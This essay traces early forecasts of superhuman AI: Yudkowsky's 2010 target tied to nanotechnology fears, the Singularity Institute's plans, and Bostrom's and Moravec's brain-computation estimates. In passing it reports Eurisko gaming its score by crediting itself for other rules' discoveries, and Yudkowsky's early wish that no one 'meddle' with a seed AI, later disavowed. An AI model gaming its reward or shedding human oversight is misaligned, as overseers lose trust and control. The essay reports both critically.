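Yudkowsky thought AI was "easy" to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate, and that uploading was much harder to speed up. He did not explain why in detail. Presumably more programmers could start writing software immediately, while uploading would first require someone to invent the scanning equipment. Altered children would also have to grow up before they could help. Nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, but that would not help anyone trying to finish before nanotechnology arrives.

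Some transhumanists preferred uploading to AI because they hoped a mind that began as human would be kinder. Yudkowsky doubted that it would be, and argued that even people who believed this should not sabotage AI projects, because fighting between the two camps would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely.

Yudkowsky based his target date entirely on the forecast date for nanotechnology. The forecast date for AI affected only his estimate of how much work it would take to meet that target. If he had forecast AI for 2050, his target would have been the same, but meeting it would have required far more work.

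### If the nanotechnology date is wrong

If nanotechnology at its current rate of progress would arrive in 2040 instead of 2010, the 2010 deadline would disappear. By Yudkowsky's own numbers, AI would then arrive twenty years before nanotechnology without any special effort, and uploading would arrive at the same time as nanotechnology.

The mistake would do little harm if rushing were safe, since he wanted the Singularity soon anyway. But the deadline also lowered his standards. He wrote that with the world at risk from nanoweapons, people could not "afford to be picky, at all" about what kind of Singularity they got. If a badly designed AI could also kill everyone, a false alarm about nanotechnology would make that outcome more likely.

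He was more worried that nanotechnology would come even sooner, perhaps around 2005, so he also planned for it arriving before AI. He proposed designing space stations in advance so that part of humanity could survive away from the fighting, and preserving knowledge about AI in a form that could outlast a nuclear war. His favourite fallback was a "brute-force" seed AI, written in advance for the extremely fast computers that nanotechnology would make possible, so that speed could make up for a crude design. The dangerous period would then last only until somebody built those computers, or slightly longer. However, he had said in 1999 that such programs would need months of debugging, and nobody could fully test one before the hardware existed.

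### Bostrom on the order of arrival

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) proposed a general policy on the order in which technologies should be developed. He had presented an earlier version at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001, and he thanked Gubrud for comments, so his view was not independent of the one Yudkowsky had adopted. He ranked the ways intelligent life on Earth might suddenly go extinct, stressing that the ranking was only a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology ranked first, above nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence. Accidental grey goo ranked sixth, because engineers could prevent it, for example by making the machines depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild.

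He put deliberate misuse first because a destructive self-copying machine seemed much easier to build than a defence against it. A ban would also be hard to enforce because nanotechnology, unlike nuclear weapons, might not need rare isotopes or large plants that inspectors can find.

Bostrom thought governments could probably not stop a profitable technology for good, so he proposed influencing the order in which technologies arrive, which he called differential technological development. He argued that people should try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up helpful ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons, and defences against nanomachines should come before many independent powers can build the machines.

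He argued that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology. Humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and a superintelligence could quickly develop defences, which would shorten the period when people had no protection against nanoweapons. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. His main exception was that anyone who thought it important to reach superintelligence through uploading might want nanotechnology first.

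Bostrom (2003) argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that if nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it and then survive superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first, it may remove the danger from nanotechnology. Suppose nanotechnology has a 20% chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence a 10% chance. With nanotechnology first, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. With superintelligence first, it could be as high as 90%.

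This calculation assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If haste raised its risk from 10% to 30%, building it first would give a 70% chance of survival, slightly worse than developing nanotechnology first. Bostrom concluded that the best course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", but care and speed can conflict. The further away nanotechnology is, the stronger the case for choosing care over speed.

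### How nanotechnology lost its place as the main worry

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the dangers of nanotechnology to a wide audience in a *Wired* article. The US government was then starting a large research programme, the National Nanotechnology Initiative, and the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley was its leading scientific spokesman. Smalley argued in public that assemblers were impossible. The Foresight Institute, which was not a neutral party, wrote that he feared for the programme's funding.

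*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two men in the chemists' magazine *C&EN*. Smalley had argued that a machine would have to control many atoms at once to steer a reaction, and that the "fingers" for this would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that his assemblers would have no such fingers, and that cells already build proteins by bringing molecules together in the right positions. Smalley replied that cell machinery works in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon.

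Smalley's finger argument is strong against a machine that picks up loose atoms one by one, but weaker against a tool that carries an atom as part of a molecule and releases it on contact. The forecasts could fail even if Drexler was right in principle, because a machine that is possible can still be many decades away.

Most of the public money went to research other than assemblers. In a later edition of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler recalled that the programme had looked from a distance like an investment in his vision, but that a closer look showed "a different reality". The word "nanotechnology" had come to cover a wide range of chemistry and materials research, as JohnFaith complained in *Wired article on Drexler* on Foresight's website. Yudkowsky had brought his date forward partly because of announced investments, but money for nanotechnology in this broad sense was poor evidence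 that assemblers were near.

Even supporters of nanotechnology began to give later dates. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4* said that a well-funded effort might produce early laboratory prototypes within a decade, but that no such effort was in sight, and gave 2030 or even 2040 as a better estimate. Treder and Phoenix's *Small Machines, Big Choices* still listed an arms race leading to global war among the risks of molecular manufacturing. In *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, the charity evaluator GiveWell was also concerned about cheap new weapons, but thought that grey goo would need deliberate design and was unsure whether grey goo was possible at all.

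The argument for building AI quickly had depended on nanotechnology being close. As nanotechnology came to seem more distant, the group's main concern became a superintelligence with the wrong goals, which had been fourth on Bostrom's list of dangers, and building AI faster no longer looked like the obvious way to safety.

### Atomically precise manufacturing in 2026

Nobody has built an assembler. Drexler's date of 2015 has passed, and so has 2020, the end of Yudkowsky's 95% range. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel later counted Yudkowsky's miss against him as a forecaster. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) reports that the desktop-scale factory Drexler imagined "remains a long-term goal".

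Researchers can now, however, do some of what Smalley doubted on a very small scale. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (June 2026), a team at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa described adding single carbon atoms to a silicon surface and removing single silicon atoms from it. The team used specially made molecules as tools and controlled where each bond formed by moving the parts mechanically. A month earlier, in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) had built small carbon structures in a similar way. They wrote that complete control over both position and bonding "remains a central challenge".

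These experiments show that the basic chemical step works, but they are far from a self-copying machine. At one atom a minute, placing just a million of an assembler's atoms would take almost two years even with no mistakes, and the microscope placing them could not copy itself.

AI has also started to do this kind of work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States developed an AI system that can build materials by moving individual molecules. According to Adrien's *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* (2026), the system spent more than 25 hours moving molecules one at a time to make a structure with electronic properties chosen in advance. In 1999 Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to supply the computers for AI, but this system ran on ordinary chips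 and was itself used to do nanotechnology.

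## The Singularity Institute's plan to build a self-improving AI by 2010

Yudkowsky explained how he intended to build a self-improving AI before nanotechnology was developed in *The Plan to Singularity*, which he published on 1 January 2000 and last revised in April 2001. He described it as the first attempt to sketch a complete path to the Singularity. The single-file version he announced was 403 kilobytes, about as long as a novel, and covered topics from software design to charity law.

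Eliezer Yudkowsky had published a design for a seed AI in 1998, and he worked backwards from it, asking what would have to exist before anyone could build it. Before dawn on 28 April 1999, he saw how a programming language he had been sketching could lead to the seed AI, and decided to write the plan. Working backwards can show that each step would make the next one easier, but not how long any step would take.

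### An AI industry built on programming tools

Yudkowsky did not think one team could build a mind, so he modeled his plan on the World Wide Web. Small groups had designed the Web's basic standards, and the rest of the world had supplied the pages. He wanted volunteers to build the core of an AI, which he called Aicore, as open-source software. Companies and hobbyists would then teach it about particular subjects.

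They would do this by writing "domdules", short for domain modules. A domdule for a company's cash flow, for example, would represent the payments as data, detect simple facts about them, such as a bill that is always late, and relate those facts to the company's goals. It would then help to invent a better payment schedule. Aicore would supply the general reasoning, so a skill it had learned in one subject, such as looking for anomalies, could carry over to another.

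To give businesses a reason to take part, Yudkowsky wanted the first products to make programming cheaper. He wrote that computing accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States. He also thought people were poorly equipped to program, because the brain has a part for seeing but none for reading code. An AI that understood programs would save money and be partway to understanding its own program, which a seed AI has to do.

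The second tool was Flare, the programming language. Flare programs, their data and eventually their running state would all use XML, a text format that lets people attach labels to anything. For example, a programmer could mark a number as a price in dollars, and other parts of the program could act on the label. Yudkowsky believed people think by attaching facts to things in this way. He had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and accused himself of "aggravated vaporware", or advertising software that does not exist.

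The plan had fourteen steps. It began with a cut-down Flare and a simple Aicore, which Yudkowsky would write in the existing language Python. Later versions would combine the two, and AIs around the world would add what they learned to a shared pool. The turning point was a "self-optimizing compiler", an idea he credited to Clemmensen. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. This one would understand programs well enough to rewrite any of them, including itself, to run faster.

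The last stage was Elisson, the seed AI. If its own computers were too slow to run Elisson, the Institute planned to quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days, at a cost of a couple of million dollars. Yudkowsky did not expect Elisson to stay at human level for long. Modern humans are better programmers than Neanderthals, he joked, so an AI that reached human intelligence should suddenly become much better at redesigning itself.

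Yudkowsky scheduled only the early steps. He hoped to release the first version of Flare within six months to a year, and to have an Aicore that did something impressive two to three years after handing the Flare project to someone else. Volunteers would need about another year to make the Aicore ready for business. He did not expect many users within four years, which made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". That left six years before 2010, which he wrote should be enough for the rest of the work.

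The rest of the work included the self-optimizing compiler and Elisson, the steps nobody knew how to carry out. The easier steps left six years of the decade for this work, and he did not separately estimate how long the hard steps would take. He called all his development times "wild guesses" that were more likely to grow than to shrink, and thought it pointless to schedule anything beyond the first versions.

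### What the money would buy

Yudkowsky estimated that the project needed about $100,000 to start, and $300,000 in hand to be sure of lasting three years. This would pay for one developer to work on Flare and for Yudkowsky to work on Aicore. He admitted that two full-time programmers were unlikely to bring about the Singularity, and described what larger sums would make possible.

| Funding | What Yudkowsky expected it to achieve |
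|---|---|
| None | Slow progress by at least three part-time volunteers |
| $100,000 to $1 million | One or two projects, with a full-time developer on each |
| About $10 million | Full development teams, able to go as far as needed "given indefinite time" |
| $100 million to $1 billion or more | The Singularity, perhaps in time to prevent a nanotechnological war |

He therefore planned to use the budget he asked for to try to raise a much larger one. Meeting the 2010 deadline would take something like the budget in the bottom row, at least a thousand times the starting sum. He hoped the money would come from Silicon Valley millionaires and wanted the Institute to become their favourite charity. He ruled out venture capital because he thought investors would probably insist on keeping the code private and the world would probably be destroyed before a start-up could go public.

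The Institute remained at the low end of this scale for years. Its May 2004 bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, which Emerson (2004) sent to the SL4 list, named the donors for March and April, who had given less than $10,000 in total. The Institute also sought people to match $10,000 in donations, all of which would go towards a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. According to Timelines, its first $100,000 matching campaign came in the winter of 2005 to 2006, when the investor Peter Thiel matched gifts up to that amount.

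### Eurisko as evidence

Yudkowsky's main evidence that a program could improve itself was Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had written around 1980. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases". Lenat stored the heuristics in the same form as the subjects they applied to, so Eurisko could also apply them to one another. It could change a rule, test the new version and keep it if it led to good results. In an example from Yudkowsky's plan, "investigate extreme cases" might become "investigate cases close to extremes".

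Eurisko's best-known success was winning the 1981 national tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller, in which players designed fleets of warships on a fixed budget. It won with a fleet of many slow, heavily armoured ships, and won again in 1982 after the organizers changed the rules. Eurisko also produced new designs for parts of computer chips. Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI. He thought matching it would be enough for the first stages of his plan, because a program that had done something no human had done could make money.

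However, Lenat had worked closely with Eurisko, throwing out its bad ideas and following up the good ones. He credited himself with about 60% of the Traveller victory and Eurisko with 40%. Eurisko could also go wrong, as when one of its new heuristics earned a very high score by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable.

Yudkowsky had never seen Eurisko's code. In *EURISKO article obtained*, a December 1999 message, he announced that he finally had a copy of one of Lenat's papers, which he had been trying to find since he was about fourteen. He published the plan a few weeks later. He called Eurisko the record holder in seed AI "since 1982, God help us all".

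He took this as a sign that AI researchers had neglected a promising approach, but it could equally have meant that the approach stalls. In *Singularity Analysis* he acknowledged that Eurisko could not program new subjects for itself, and expected his own AI to meet the same obstacle. He guessed that this would be the last obstacle before superintelligence, though he gave the guess "no great force". Eurisko was reasonable evidence for the first Aicore and very weak evidence for Elisson. Lenat thought programs of this kind stopped making progress because they knew too little, and he spent the following decades on Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense knowledge by hand.

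### A private team and a published guess

The plan lasted about eight months. By 1 September 2000, weeks after the Institute's founding, Yudkowsky had marked large parts of it as obsolete. He attributed this to a new version of his seed AI design, which he had rushed out that May for a Foresight Institute gathering. He replaced the fourteen steps with three stages of a single AI, to be designed by a private team. He also dropped open-source development and decided that an AI industry might be unnecessary. He kept the old plan as a fallback in case the problem turned out to be harder than he expected.

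In spring 2001 the Institute announced that donations to it were now tax-deductible. Its long-term purpose, according to the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, was to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become the first AI more intelligent than humans.

The Institute also published a forecast that its "final-stage AI" would pass human level "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". It added that this was only a guess, as with all basic research, and depended heavily on funding. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) dates the forecast to 2001.

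The method had changed completely since January 2000, from a worldwide industry to a handful of people, but the most likely date was still about 2010. An estimate based on the work involved should have changed too. A simpler explanation is that the date came from the nanotechnology deadline and Yudkowsky's own expectations, which were almost the same as the Institute's, so the guess was not an independent forecast.

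The caveat about funding partly excuses the missed forecast, since the Institute never had the money its founder thought necessary. But governments and companies with far larger budgets didn't build such an AI by 2010 either, so lack of money was not the only obstacle.

The new plan also made progress harder for outsiders to judge. Under the old plan, anyone could have seen whether programmers were using Flare or businesses were buying Aicore products. The new plan's first milestones were internal. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky 2001) lists them as getting the parts of the AI to work separately, and then getting them to work together to produce a single thought, with every step arranged in advance by the programmers. The Singularity Institute had reached neither milestone by August 2001.

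Flare outlasted the plan it came from. The Institute launched it as an open-source project in July 2001 under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin. Garfinkel quotes the project's documentation, which promised solutions to problems "that cannot realistically be solved in any other language", as an example of overconfidence. The Institute cancelled Flare in 2003. By then it had shifted its focus to Friendly AI, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the organization.

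### Why Yudkowsky stopped hurrying

In the original plan, Yudkowsky worried less about the AI than about people who might interfere with it. His "nightmare scenario" was that Elisson would be ready to run and the Institute's directors would lose their nerve, or demand that the AI obey something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He wanted the engineers to make these decisions, and counted "not meddling with the seed AI" among the risks people had to take. He wanted later versions of Aicore to have a safe set of goals, but he thought that whoever understood the AI best was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal", and that this was enough of a safeguard.

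By June 2001 Yudkowsky was taking the problem of making an AI benevolent more seriously. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the design features an AI would need to be benevolent and discussed how its psychology might differ from a human's. He still expected to build an AI soon.

The larger change came over the next two years, and he described it in a series of autobiographical essays in 2008. When he was younger, he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and then do it. If that were true, making the machine intelligent would also make it safe, and the only real danger would be finishing too late. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he explained how he came to see intelligence as the ability to steer the world towards a goal, whatever that goal is. A superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and might be extremely good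 at achieving something worthless.

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, from the same series, is about what this meant for his own plans. He realized that he could have destroyed the world if he had built the AI he had once planned. Good intentions would not have helped, and nobody would have had a chance to correct the mistake. He concluded that the only rule that could have saved him, given how little he knew then, was to refuse to go ahead until he positively knew it was safe.

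Yudkowsky had set the 2010 target because he assumed that almost any Singularity would be a victory over nanotechnology, but he no longer believed that.

The Institute had adopted a similar rule by 2004. Emerson's bulletin stated that the Institute would not start a project that might threaten humanity's survival until it had proof that the result would be good for everyone. The Institute still planned to build the world's first artificial general intelligence, and believed its theory of how to do so was almost complete. The theory of how to make one Friendly needed much more work. The development team had two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky. Under this rule the Institute could no longer promise a date, because it could not predict when it would have the ideas the proof required.

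Garfinkel objects that in these recollections Yudkowsky mostly admits his mistake about the danger of building an AI quickly, and does not examine why he thought a tiny team could do it at all. The objection is fair with regard to the forecast, because a person can learn that a project is dangerous and still overestimate how close it is to working. As late as about 2005, Yudkowsky was recruiting for a team that he thought could be very small if its members were brilliant enough.

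### From building AI to studying it

In April 2003, Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that he hoped to attract brilliant programmers to the Institute with a book on rationality. That idea presumably grew into the long series of posts that he later used to start LessWrong. The site became one of the Institute's main sources of recruits and donations, which Yudkowsky had not planned in 2000.

The Institute gave up building AI gradually. In 2008 it helped fund OpenCog, an open-source AI project led by its research director, Ben Goertzel. OpenCog was closer to the abandoned plan than anything else the Institute had supported since Flare. The Institute later gave OpenCog less priority, and Goertzel left as research director in 2010.

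The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (August 2011) included no project to build an AI and no date for one. The Institute's mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society, whoever created it. It planned to work on open problems in Friendly AI theory, recruit researchers at universities and mathematics competitions, and run the Singularity Summit, which drew about 1,000 people a year. With another $500,000, it would hire two more full-time researchers, offer prizes and hold a summer school for gifted students. Yudkowsky was to finish his books on rationality and then return to research. The plan listed "estimate prospects for AGI development" among the research tasks still to do.

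## Bostrom's 1998 estimate from brain hardware

Yudkowsky tied his dates to his own designs and to the threat of nanotechnology, while Nick Bostrom was working on a date that depended on neither. In *Genius dogs*, an October 1997 post to the Extropians list, Bostrom (1997) said he was writing a paper on why superintelligence might well arrive "within 30 or 40 years or sooner", even without nanotechnology. He finished a first version that December and published it in a futures studies journal in 1998 as *How Long Before Superintelligence?* The paper outlined the case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the 21st century, or by about 2033.

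Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power, worked out when computers would match it, and then asked whether anyone would know how to program them by then. He stated every input to the calculation, so readers can change a number and see how much the date changes.

### Counting signals in the brain

Bostrom started from the brain's wiring. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, and each has about 5,000 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another. He assumed that a signal crosses each synapse about 100 times a second and carries about 5 bits of information. Multiplying these together gives

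10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17,

which he rounded down to 10^17 ops. The calculation treats one bit arriving at a synapse as one computer operation, which is a convention and not a measurement.

He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because the brain seems to be very redundant. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. A neuron's response can also depend on the exact timing of its inputs, and he calculated that simulating the brain millisecond by millisecond would multiply the estimate by ten. He left this tenfold increase out because he thought his other figures were already on the high side.

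Bostrom's average firing rate of 100 times a second was almost certainly too high. Joseph Carlsmith (2020) studied the brain's computing power for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that wanted to know when AI might match human abilities. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, he thought neurons most plausibly fire between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average. Putting those rates into the formula gives between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15 ops, which is 100 to 1,000 times lower than Bostrom's estimate.

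### Moravec's comparison with the retina

Bostrom's other estimate, 10^14 ops, came from Hans Moravec. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it unusually well and engineers had written programs that did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling edges or movement in its own small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or 10^9, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and scaling up by that ratio gives 10^14 for the whole brain.

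That allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, and Moravec agreed that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumed very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together, without imitating each one.

Moravec supported the figure with an example from chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. However, Moravec had no separate evidence for that fraction. If Kasparov could apply only a three-hundredth, the same reasoning would give about 10^15 instructions a second for the brain.

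The journal that published Moravec's article also published responses to it, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Robin Hanson wrote that the article had made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about how soon AI would arrive. Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina was a good model for the whole brain, because it is flat and highly specialized, while the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) is a dense three-dimensional network that might do far more computing. He based his own estimate on cortical columns, which are clusters of about 100 neurons. He assumed about 10^8 columns, each linked to about 1% of the others, which makes 10^14 links. At 100 signals a second per link, that comes to 10^16 ops, between Bostrom's two figures.

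Sandberg also objected to scaling up by volume. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and he concluded that Moravec's total might be too small. This looks like a slip, since a smaller multiplier gives a smaller total, between 10^12 and 10^13. Moravec replied that volume was the better guide, because evolution should get as much computing as it can out of each piece of tissue, however many cells it contains. He accepted that the retina might be unusually efficient, which would make his estimate too high, or that its need to be transparent might have limited its efficiency, which would make the estimate too low. Bostrom leaned towards thinking it was too high, since evolution has presumably optimized basic tasks like edge detection more than abstract thought.

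Corrections in Carlsmith's review reverse the order of Bostrom's two estimates, making the one based on the retina the higher. The retina does much more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can anticipate where a moving object is going and signal that something expected has failed to appear. Recent neural networks that predict the retina's output use about 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second, and scaling these up gives 10^16 to 10^20 for the whole brain. Carlsmith put little weight on the retina models and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 was enough, which is well inside the range Bostrom had published 22 years earlier.

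### From operations to dates

Bostrom started from the speed of the fastest supercomputer in December 1997, 1.5 × 10^12 ops. He extrapolated at two rates, with speed doubling every eighteen months, the usual statement of Moore's law, or every twelve months, as the latest data then suggested. The table reproduces his calculation exactly.

| Brain's computing power | Doublings needed | Date at 12 months each | Date at 18 months each | Bostrom's dates |
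|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 ops | 6.1 | January 2004 | January 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 10^17 ops | 16.0 | End of 2013 | End of 2021 | 2015 to 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 ops (before rounding) | 17.3 | Early 2015 | End of 2023 | None given |

His dates for 10^17 are one to two years too late. He probably calculated them from the unrounded figure, which matches them almost perfectly. His 2008 date is also about a year late, for no obvious reason. These errors matter little compared with the uncertainty about the brain, since every factor of ten in the estimate moves the date by three to five years. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28, some of them for very detailed simulations. At Bostrom's two rates, that range equals 53 to 80 years of progress.

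The dates are for the world's best supercomputer, which AI researchers would probably not be allowed to use. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for them to get equally powerful machines. That moves the lower estimate to 2014–2018 and the upper one to 2025–2034. The year 2034 is close to the end of his "first third" of the century.

Moravec used the same 10^14 but arrived at the 2020s because he asked when that much power would cost about $1,000. He thought nobody would use a $20 million computer to imitate one person while millions of real people were available for less. David Villa, another commentator, answered that the money would be well spent just to prove it could be done, and that slightly more might buy something smarter than a person. Moravec replied that the real cost would be hundreds of millions of dollars and that nobody with that much money saw the need. He later moved his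 date back. Grace (2015) quotes him as writing in 2009 that home computers would need another 20 or 30 years.

Bostrom expected existing silicon chips to reach their physical limit in about 2007, though computing had changed technologies before, from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He therefore thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years, or about 2012. Later forecasts would have to rely on what is physically possible, which shows what people could build but not when. By this standard, the dates for 10^14 are reasonable extrapolations, but the dates for 10^17 all fall after the point where he thought Moore's law stopped being a good argument.

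### Learning how the brain learns

Computers as powerful as the brain would still need the right program, and Bostrom proposed modeling it on the brain. Researchers would find out how a newborn's brain is organized and the rules by which its connections change, build something similar in a computer, and let it learn as a child does. He thought existing cameras, microphones and robot limbs would let it sense and act on the world.

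At the time, most practical neural networks learned by backpropagation, a method that works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it to reduce that error. Bostrom thought this worked well only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, and that the real world would rarely supply such detailed corrections. He had more hope for Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the neurons it joins are active together. In his December version, Bostrom (1997) called it "perfectly scaleable". By the next autumn he wrote only that it might scale better, and that the brain presumably also learned from rewards. He was wrong about backpropagation, which developers use to train today's largest AI models.

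He suspected that the recipe for intelligence was short, and in his October message he guessed that a person could memorize a "universal intelligence algorithm". He illustrated this with a thought experiment in which twenty poodles are trained to follow simple coded instructions and uploaded to a gigantic computer. The dogs would carry out the algorithm step by step, with a majority vote to correct any dog that got bored. Together they would perform like a genius, although no dog would understand anything. If the algorithm is that short, neuroscientists don't need to understand most of the brain to find it.

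The main objection to this idea was that much of the brain's wiring may be inborn. If every mental ability depends on its own intricate circuit, refined over a very long period of evolution, copying the brain would be a huge job. Bostrom relied on evidence that the cortex is flexible, especially early in life. When experimenters rerouted visual signals in newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, it became sensitive to visual features. When people blind since early childhood read Braille, their visual cortex can process what their fingers feel. When young children suffer damage to the cortex, other areas often take over the lost functions. He added that the cortex looks remarkably similar across regions and even across species, and that human intelligence evolved too quickly for evolution to have built much specific knowledge into it.

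Bostrom also discussed evidence that didn't fit so well. People who lose the hippocampus, a deeper structure, can no longer learn new facts or remember new events, and no other brain area takes over. Whales and dolphins have larger cortices than humans but no abstract language. Bostrom thought the difference might simply be that humans have an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, re-examined many of the classic studies of brain flexibility in animals and patients. They found problems that cast doubt on the idea that healthy brain tissue takes on a new role after an injury or the loss of a sense. If they are right, much of Bostrom's case against inborn wiring fails, though his points about the uniform cortex and the speed of human evolution would still hold.

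Bostrom's date for the software was 2012, fifteen years away, and he called it "a wild guess". He defended it by pointing out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier and that its tools were improving quickly. This shows that the field was moving fast, but it doesn't show how much work remained.

By Bostrom's estimates, a computer capable of 10^14 ops might exist by 2004, eight years before anyone knew how to program it. Building a human-level AI with so little computing power would also require the most knowledge, because programmers would have to replace whole groups of a thousand neurons with something simpler. He acknowledged that they might learn to do this only after building a human-level AI with more computing power, in which case the dates for 10^14 would be irrelevant to when the first one arrived.

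### AI's past failures and the step to superintelligence

An obvious objection was that AI researchers had promised intelligent machines before and then made little progress in the 1970s and 1980s. Bostrom answered that they could not have succeeded, because their computers were far too weak. He relied on Moravec's history of the field. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second, roughly the power of an insect's brain. Budgets had fallen along with prices, and researchers who had used $10 million machines in the 1960s were using $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Their computing power started to rise only in the 1990s, and programs then began to read text and recognize speech.

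A million instructions per second is a hundred-millionth of even the lower brain estimate. With so little computing power, AI would have failed whether or not researchers had the right ideas, so the failures are very weak evidence of how hard those ideas are to find. This is a good answer to the claim that the failures prove AI impossible, but it is no evidence that the ideas would come quickly once the hardware was ready. Hanson was among those who doubted that computing power had been the main obstacle.

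Bostrom expected superintelligence soon after human-level AI, partly for the reasons Good and Vinge had given. He also expected funding to rise sharply once human-level AI existed. His most distinctive argument was that machines can share skills by copying. A human expert can pass on expertise only by teaching, which is slow, but an AI could load another AI's program or trained connections and immediately perform as well. He gave no figure for how long the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence would take.

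### The first two postscripts and a longer horizon

Bostrom later added four postscripts to the paper. In October 1998 he reported that the US Department of Energy had ordered a 10^13 ops computer for $85 million, to be ready in 2000. This was nearly four times as much computing power per dollar as the government order he had mentioned in the original paper, a machine of 3 × 10^12 ops for $94 million. In August 2000 he thought hardware was ahead of schedule, because IBM was planning Blue Gene, a machine of more than 10^15 ops, for about 2005. His extrapolation did not reach that speed until 2007, even with computing power doubling every year. Because Blue Gene would get its speed from a huge number of processors, he suggested tracking how much computing power a fixed sum such as $100 million could buy, rather than the speed of a single processor. He noted that software progress was harder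 to measure.

In the meantime, Bostrom had written a shorter version of the argument for professional futurists. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000, published in *Futures* in 2003), he argued that human-level AI might well arrive within fifty years. He used a more cautious doubling time of two years and still expected computers to reach 10^17 ops before 2019.

That date depended on Blue Gene. The fastest machine Bostrom mentioned as already running had about 10^13 ops, more than thirteen doublings short of 10^17, which gives a date of about 2026. Starting from Blue Gene's planned 10^15 ops in 2005 takes fewer than seven doublings and gives 2018. In October 2005 the fastest Blue Gene machine ran at 2.6 × 10^14 ops, which gives about 2023 by the same method. Bostrom wrote that the exact numbers didn't matter much, since computers would almost certainly match the brain well before 2050.

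He was more tentative about software than he had been in 1998. He dropped the fifteen-year guess and wrote that nobody could rigorously predict the timing. He still hoped to copy the brain's principles and produce a program that could learn like a toddler. As a second route, he described uploading, in which nanomachines would take apart a frozen brain and record every neuron and synapse, so nobody would need to understand how thought works. He had ended the December 1997 version with a remark that nanotechnology would quickly lead to superintelligence, but had cut it from the revised paper. He now also allowed that AI research might bring diminishing returns, with each improvement harder to find than the last.

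*Futures* printed five commentaries on the article. Bostrom answered them in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, where he stated his claim as a "substantial probability" that machines would outsmart humans within fifty years. Ellen Jenkins had accused him of treating processing speed as a measure of intelligence. He replied that he used the brain's speed only to estimate the hardware needed, and that intelligence also depended on software. Jerry Ravetz thought that anyone familiar with the malfunctions of real computer systems would stop fantasizing about ever-smarter machines. Bostrom accepted that growing complexity could be a problem for hand-written programs, but pointed out that brains work reliably with very unreliable parts, and that programs modelled on them might do the same. He agreed that software was a harder problem than hardware.

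### The last two postscripts

By October 2005 computers had passed the 10^14 ops that Moravec thought a brain required. The speed of the fastest machine had doubled about every thirteen months since December 1997, close to the faster of Bostrom's two rates. Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. This was still consistent with his paper, because he had expected neuroscience to take until 2012 and AI researchers to wait up to ten years for the best hardware.

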